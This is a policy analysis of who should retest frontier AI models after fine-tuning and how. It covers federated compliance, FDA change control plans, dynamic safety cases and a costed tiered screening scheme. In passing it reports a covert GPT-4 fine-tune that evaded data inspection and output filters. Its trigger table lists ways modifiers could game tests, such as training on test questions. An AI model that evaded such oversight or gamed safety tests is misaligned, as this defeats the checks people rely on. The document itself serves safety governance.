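The original developer usually has the most expertise. It knows how it trained the model, has the original version for comparison and can test a copy that doesn't refuse requests. Hacker and Holweg cite the economic principle that a duty should fall on whoever can prevent the harm most cheaply. One developer taking precautions at the source is more efficient than a thousand modifiers each doing so. But if the developer has published the weights, it may never see a particular fine-tune. Williams and colleagues doubt that developers can predict or address the risks of every possible modification, and warn that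 strict duties could lead developers to restrict modifications too much.

The modifier knows the training data and what the model is for. A hospital can tell that a model's advice about a drug is out of date, which a developer's general safety test would probably miss. But the same hospital may have nobody who can test whether the model helps with biological weapons, and may not be allowed to hold the test questions. Williams and colleagues point out that a modifier who holds the weights may be better able to find and fix a problem than one who fine-tunes the model through a developer's service.

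For closed models, the company that hosts the fine-tuning service is probably best placed to run routine tests. It holds the weights, sees the training data and can refuse to switch on a model that fails. It can also build one automated test and use it for thousands of customers. OpenAI's service ran a check like this in 13 minutes. But Williams and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers covertly fine-tuned GPT-4 to act on harmful instructions, evading inspection of the training data and filters on the model's inputs and outputs. A host also loses customers if it rejects too many models. OpenAI is closing its service, and someone who tunes open weights on rented chips may be using a host that never checks the result.

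Overall, they recommend that the law make original developers reduce the risks from later modifications, and place targeted duties on modifiers only where they can still raise the risk to an unacceptable level. This makes sense given the costs. One expensive worst-case test of the original model can cover many ordinary fine-tunes, while a duty on every modifier would cost far more and would mostly fall on people whose models pose little risk.

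None of these testers is independent. Outside evaluators would be partly independent, but Chan told Axios that they depend on companies for access and so have to "stay on their good side". They also see confidential information. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) considers the narrower job of checking whether a company is following its own safety framework. These reviews have their own costs and security risks, but an outsider could check once a year whether a developer had retested its updates as promised, which takes much less work than repeating every test.

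### Federated compliance

Hacker and Holweg propose dividing the work between the original developer and the modifier, an arrangement they call federated compliance.

1. The original developer tests its model on standard benchmarks and documents the results.
2. The modifier, or both companies together, runs the same tests on the modified version.
3. They compare the results to see what the modification changed.
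4. The modifier also tests its version in the setting where people will use it.

Comparing a modified model with the original is partly a way to determine liability. For example, a company might fine-tune a general model to decide who can buy car insurance, and the modified model might discriminate against some customers. If the original model discriminates in the same way, its developer is ultimately responsible. If only the modified model does, the fine-tuning is at fault and the modifier is responsible. If both contributed, the developer and the modifier may share liability.

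Developers could voluntarily deposit a copy of each original model in a shared repository to make such comparisons possible. Hacker and Holweg suggest a new law under which courts could presume that a developer was at fault if it had deposited nothing. The developer could rebut that presumption, for example by giving evidence to a neutral third party. A second voluntary register would list modified models.

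Before releasing a substantially modified model, a modifier would have to evaluate the risks in proportion to the change. For a minor modification, it could do a "consequence scan" instead of testing the model. The scan is a structured review of how the change might harm each group of people it affects. A modification would count as substantial if it took more than a third of the computing used to train the original model, or if the scan revealed a major risk.

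Small firms that mainly adapt existing models would get further relief. They could use consequence scanning, established codes of conduct and documentation templates instead of the full programme of tests. They would still be liable for any harm, since product liability and tort law generally apply regardless of a company's size.

The proposal deals well with the problem that each company knows only half of what matters. It also lets 10,000 modifiers compare their results with a single test of the original model, but they still have to run 10,000 tests of their own, so it cuts the total work by about half at most. Once thousands of companies have the test questions, some will train on them, on purpose or by accident, and their scores will become unreliable. Developers would also be reluctant to share questions about biological weapons.

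Deciding who is to blame is harder than the insurance example suggests. Hacker and Holweg would generally attribute a fault to the modification unless the original model also shows it with statistical significance. If the original gives a discriminatory answer 1% of the time, a test with 100 prompts has a 37% chance of finding none, and the modifier could then be blamed for a fault it inherited.

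The relief for small firms is the weakest part. Hacker and Holweg do not treat small fine-tunes as safe, because even minimal training can cause emergent misalignment. But a consequence scan depends on foresight, and emergent misalignment surprised the researchers who discovered it. A small firm reviewing its plan to train on old software might anticipate security flaws in the model's code, but would hardly expect dangerous advice about unrelated things. Nearly any company that can afford to fine-tune a covered model can also afford a $43 refusal test, which could catch some of what the scan would miss.

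## Which changes could call for a full, a partial or no new assessment?

A full new assessment makes sense when a change could have used up the safety margin, such as training on virology or a very large amount of new training. Most fine-tunes need only a short automated test, and those that do badly on it need further tests of whatever got worse. No single trigger reliably sorts changes into these groups, so a workable rule has to combine several.

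### Six possible triggers

| Trigger | What it catches | What it misses | How someone could game it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute used | Very large runs, such as Cursor's | Cheap removal of refusals | Split one run into several, or between companies |
| Type of training data | Training on virology or hacking | Damage from harmless-looking data | Mix the sensitive data into a large ordinary set |
| Measured change in behaviour | Any change the tests cover, whatever its cause | Changes the tests don't cover | Train on the test questions, or pick a lenient grader |
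| Change of use or access | New tools, new users, published weights | New weights in an unchanged product | Describe the original purpose very broadly |
| Time elapsed | Slow drift and better elicitation methods | Anything that goes wrong between dates | Release a risky update just after a test |
| Sum of changes since the last full assessment | Many small steps in one direction | One small step that does great harm | Rename the product and restart the count |

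The type of data is a good warning sign when someone deliberately adds dangerous knowledge, but it is much less useful for predicting accidental harm to a model's safeguards. No reviewer would have flagged the everyday instructions in the Alpaca dataset, yet fine-tuning on them weakened GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals. A measured change in behaviour is the most direct of the six kinds of evidence, but the modifier has to pay for the tests.

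A model's use can change without anyone deciding to change it. CERRE describes a company that licenses a general-purpose assistant for all its staff, including the HR department. HR staff first use it to summarise CVs, and some later use it to compare candidates. The weights haven't changed, and the provider may not know that its assistant now influences hiring.

A rule about fine-tuning also covers only one kind of change. CERRE sorts the changes that can affect an AI system's risk into four layers: the model, the tools and instructions around it, the safeguards, and the people responsible for oversight. A developer that loosens an output filter without changing any model weights may add more risk than one that retrains the model.

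### How the FDA approves changes in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) faces a similar problem with AI in medical devices, such as software that reads scans. A manufacturer needs the agency's authorisation to sell a device, and must generally apply again before making a change that affects the device's intended use or could significantly affect its safety or effectiveness. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* (Almarie, Gonzalez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2025) reports a median review time of 162 days for AI devices authorised in 2024. At that pace, a manufacturer that retrained its model every three months would have a new version ready before the agency had finished reviewing the last one.

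The FDA's answer is the predetermined change control plan, which the agency reviews together with the device. The current guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), divides the plan into the same three parts as the December 2024 edition, which describes them as follows.

1. A description of each planned change, including its effect on performance, how often it will happen, and whether software or a person will make it.
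2. A protocol for each change, covering how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, test it against criteria set in advance and release the update.
3. An assessment of the benefits and risks, and of how the protocol deals with the risks.

FDA's *Final Guidance* (2025), a staff webinar on the 2024 edition, explains that the third part has to cover the changes together as well as one by one. That part also compares each modified version with the device before any of the changes, so small losses can't build up unnoticed, as they could if each version were compared only with the previous one.

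The FDA wants each plan to contain only a few specific changes that the manufacturer can test. Suitable changes include retraining on new data of the same kind to improve accuracy, accepting images from another make of scanner, and adapting the device to a subgroup of the patients it already serves. Every change must keep the device within its intended use.

A change needs no new submission if the plan describes it and the manufacturer follows the protocol, which includes meeting the performance criteria. Otherwise, the ordinary rules apply and the manufacturer will probably need a new submission. Changes too minor to need a submission don't have to be in the plan. If the manufacturer departs from the plan, the device generally becomes "adulterated and misbranded" in law, and the agency can have it seized.

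In the webinar, the FDA gave the example of an imaging system that highlights possible cancers. The manufacturer's plan allows retraining to make detection faster, as long as sensitivity (the share of real cases the system finds) and specificity (the share of healthy cases it does not flag) stay above a set level. The manufacturer retrains the system, makes it 20% faster with equivalent accuracy, and can release the update without asking the FDA again. The manufacturer then wants to change the dose of the imaging drug used with the system. It must make a new submission for this change, because the plan doesn't cover doses and the change could affect patients' safety.

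*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* reports an update made under such a plan. The device, Fibresolve, helps doctors diagnose the lung disease idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis. The updated version had to meet the same targets for sensitivity and specificity as the original. No patient's data could appear in both the training set and the test set, and the developers checked that the new version was no worse than the old one for particular groups of patients.

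Most manufacturers don't use the plans, which are optional. Almarie and colleagues found a plan in the public summaries of 28 of the 168 AI devices authorised in 2024 (16.7%). They suggest that manufacturers are still unsure how to manage a changing model under the FDA's rules. The final guidance came out only in December 2024, so the share may have grown since.

### Where the comparison with medical devices fails

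Fibresolve has one intended use, so two percentages describe most of what matters about an update. A general-purpose model has many uses, and the harms that worry lawmakers are ones its developer doesn't intend. Under a plan for such a model, the developer could show that the updated model still writes good contracts without showing whether it helps with cyberattacks.

According to *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring*, the FDA's plans also don't permit new intended uses or unrestricted replacement of the model. Users find new uses for a chatbot every day, and no developer could list them in advance. The plan also depends on one manufacturer controlling the device. If an AI developer publishes its weights, thousands of modifiers can change them without having seen the plan.

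A developer could still use part of the method by basing its plan on harms instead of uses. For example, the plan might allow any fine-tune, whatever its purpose, if its best score on an intrusion test is below 50% and it refuses at least 97% of a fixed set of harmful requests. The developer would have to set those thresholds before seeing the results.

Even for narrower systems, it is unclear how much detail such a plan needs. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* notes that the Act's exception for changes planned in advance doesn't say how precisely the provider must describe them. A plan that permitted "periodic retraining to improve performance" would cover almost any change.

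### Retesting only the claims a change affects

Another way to avoid repeating the whole assessment is to maintain what engineers call a dynamic safety case, which is kept up to date as the model changes. According to *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (2024), Denney, Pai and Habli coined the term for a safety case that lasts through a system's whole life. UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous systems, requires safety performance indicators, measurements that show when a claim in the safety case may no longer be true.

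For a fine-tuned model, the developer would write down each safety claim, the evidence for it, and what that evidence depends on, such as the weights, the filters or the list of approved customers. When something changes, the developer would retest the claims whose evidence depends on it and keep the other claims without retesting them. The table shows how this might work for an invented safety case.

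| Claim | After fine-tuning | After adding a search tool | After publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| The best intrusion score is below the danger level | Retest | Retest | Allow a larger margin |
| The model refuses 97% of harmful requests | Retest | Retest briefly | Drop the claim |
| Filters stop most harmful answers | Check with the new model's answers | Check | Drop the claim |
| Only vetted customers have access | Keep | Keep | Drop the claim |

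A partial reassessment saves the least work after fine-tuning, because fine-tuning changes the model's weights and nearly every claim about a model depends on them. The developer could run a quick check on all of those claims, then run the longer tests only where the check shows a difference.

No one seems to have published a trial of this method on a frontier model through a series of fine-tunes. In its list of problems that still need research, *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) includes when and how developers should update a safety case after deployment. OpenAI's new safety cases for training runs may provide some experience, but they cover a model that its developer still controls.

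### A scheme with tiers

These ideas fit together in a scheme with three levels of testing before release and monitoring afterwards.

1. Every change to a covered model gets an automated screen. It compares the new version with the last one that had a full assessment, on refusals, behaviour and short capability tests. It also checks that the replies make sense, and tests a reasoning model with its reasoning both on and off.
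2. A change gets targeted tests if the screen raises a flag, or if the training data or the planned use is sensitive. Testers send more prompts on the subject in question, have experts read some of the answers, and do some elicitation.
3. A change gets a full assessment if the targeted tests leave the safety margin in doubt. Very large training runs and the publication of weights go straight to this level.
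4. After release, the developer watches for misuse and unexpected behaviour, and turns what it finds into new tests for the screen.

Compute, data, use and access can therefore only move a change up a level. They cannot exempt it from the screen, so a modifier gains little by keeping compute low or disguising the data.

Monitoring needs to include scheduled retests, because incident reports miss gradual declines in performance. The FDA's database of harmful events has this weakness, according to *AEGIS*, because a gradual decline isn't a reportable event. Developers can't monitor how people use downloaded weights, so publishing weights calls for a full assessment beforehand.

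The screen has to be strict about what counts as a flag. Suppose it contains 20 separate tests, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm. An unchanged model would then fail at least one test

1 − 0.95^20 = 64%

of the time. To bring this down to 1%, each test needs a false-alarm rate of about 0.05%, which means ignoring differences smaller than about 3.5 standard errors. Detecting a drop in refusals from 98% to 96% then takes about 2,700 prompts per model instead of 1,140. At the earlier price of $75 per million output tokens, 20 tests of that size would cost about $2,000, before grading and before any long reasoning.

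### What the scheme would cost

Screening 10,000 fine-tunes at $2,000 each costs $20 million. If 1% of them go on to a full assessment at $500,000 each, that adds $50 million. The total is $70 million, compared with $5 billion for assessing all 10,000 in full.

But the screen will miss some dangerous fine-tunes. In the earlier calculation, each dangerous fine-tune would cause $1 billion of harm and a full assessment had a 50% chance of averting it, so each miss adds $500 million of expected harm. The figures in the table are based on an assumption that the screen misses one dangerous fine-tune in five.

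| Share that are dangerous | Number in 10,000 | Missed | Extra expected harm | Cheaper overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 20 | $10 billion | Assessing all in full |
| 0.1% | 10 | 2 | $1 billion | Tiers |
| 0.01% | 1 | 0.2 | $100 million | Tiers |
| 0.001% | 0.1 | 0.02 | $10 million | Tiers |

The tiers cost $4.93 billion less than assessing everything, so they are the better choice unless the screen misses about ten or more dangerous fine-tunes. In the last row, they cost less than assessing everything but aren't worth using, because they cost $70 million and avert only $40 million of harm.

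False alarms could push spending over budget more easily than misses could. Harmless fine-tunes change a model somewhat, so the screen will probably flag far more than 1% of them. If it flagged 20% and all of those went to a full assessment, the total cost would rise to about $1 billion. The targeted tests prevent this. If they cost $20,000 each and cleared 95% of the flagged models, testing 2,000 models would add $40 million, and the total would be $110 million. Both the $20,000 and the 95% are guesses, and the scheme depends heavily on the 95%.

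### Four changes

The details of these cases are invented, and each starts from a covered model that has had a full assessment.

Suppose a shop trains an adapter on 5,000 of its own customer chats to give the model a friendlier style. The training uses very little compute and the data is harmless, so the adapter gets only the screen. The refusal results matter most, because training on cheerful, helpful answers has weakened refusals before. If the refusal rate falls from 98% to 93%, the shop can add examples of refusals, train again and repeat the screen, without needing biologists to find the cause. If the screen finds no problems, the original assessment still applies.

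Suppose a university trains the model on 50,000 virology papers, about 400 million tokens. For a trillion-parameter model this takes 2.4 × 10^21 FLOP, a tiny fraction of the original compute, but because of the subject the model should go straight to targeted tests, even if the screen finds nothing. Suppose also that experts set the danger level on a biology test at 55%, and the original model's best score was 40%. If the tuned model scores 42%, the testers can reasonably stop there. If it scores 49% on 400 questions, the true figure could be as high as 54%, which leaves almost no margin for gains from better prompts or tools. The university must then either get a full assessment or give up the project. It should also find out whether the developer filtered virology out of the pretraining data, because if so, the original testers may never have seen what the model can do with this knowledge.

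A software company spends six weeks on reinforcement learning to make the model better at long programming tasks, using 40% as much compute as the original training. This calls for a full assessment, which the company should plan before it starts. Hacking is the obvious concern, but the company can't rely on the old biology results either. In its hacking tests, gpt-oss lacked skills such as handling tools and managing time. A model that learns these skills from programming could use them on a long task in any field. Testers should also look for workarounds like those Cursor's model found in its exercises. Running the screen on one checkpoint a day would cost $84,000 over the six weeks and might reveal a problem before training ends.

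The last case is a developer's tenth small update in a year. Each update lowers the refusal rate by 0.4 points, from 98% at the start to 94% after the tenth. With 2,700 prompts, each drop is about one standard error or less, so a developer that compared each version with the one before would probably pass all ten, although the total drop is more than seven standard errors. If it had compared each version with a fixed baseline instead, the screen would probably have flagged the drop by the fifth update, and the developer would have needed only targeted refusal tests and some retraining. Capability can drift in the same way. If each update also added one point to the intrusion score in the earlier example, the score would have risen from 48% to 58%, and the margin would have shrunk from 12 points to 2. The tenth update would then need a full assessment, even though it was no larger than the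 first.

### Objections to tiers

A screen finds only what its designers thought to test. One built from OpenAI's tests of early 2025 would have cleared the sycophantic GPT-4o. Random full assessments of models that passed the screen would help a little, but 20 of them would cost $10 million, and even if all 20 found no danger, the true rate of dangerous models among those that passed could still be as high as about 15%. Building harmful fine-tunes on purpose and counting how many the screen catches is cheaper. Screening 100 of them would cost $200,000, and if the screen caught 90, the true catch rate would be between roughly 83% and 94%. Deliberate examples may be easier to catch than natural ones, however, so the catch rate for natural ones could be lower.

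Repeated use also makes a screen less reliable as its questions leak. A company that hosts fine-tuning can keep the questions secret and report only which subject failed, but people who hold the weights have to send the model to a tester or run the questions themselves. New questions help, as long as the tester also runs them on the original model to keep the comparison fair.

Small modifiers can reasonably object to the price. The screen costs over 30 times as much as the law firm's $60 fine-tune, and some firms would give up or choose a smaller model that the law doesn't cover. Choosing a smaller model isn't a bad outcome for safety. A host could screen one adapter with a shorter set of tests for perhaps $100, though this would catch only large changes.

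The hardest objection to answer is that the developer will usually decide when a margin is "in doubt". Setting the thresholds in a change-control plan before training reduces the temptation to be lenient. Medical device makers have a stronger reason to write strict plans, because the FDA can refuse to authorise a weak one. No agency has that power over frontier models under the state laws in California, New York or Illinois, so a developer there could adopt all four levels but set the thresholds so high that almost no change would reach the third.
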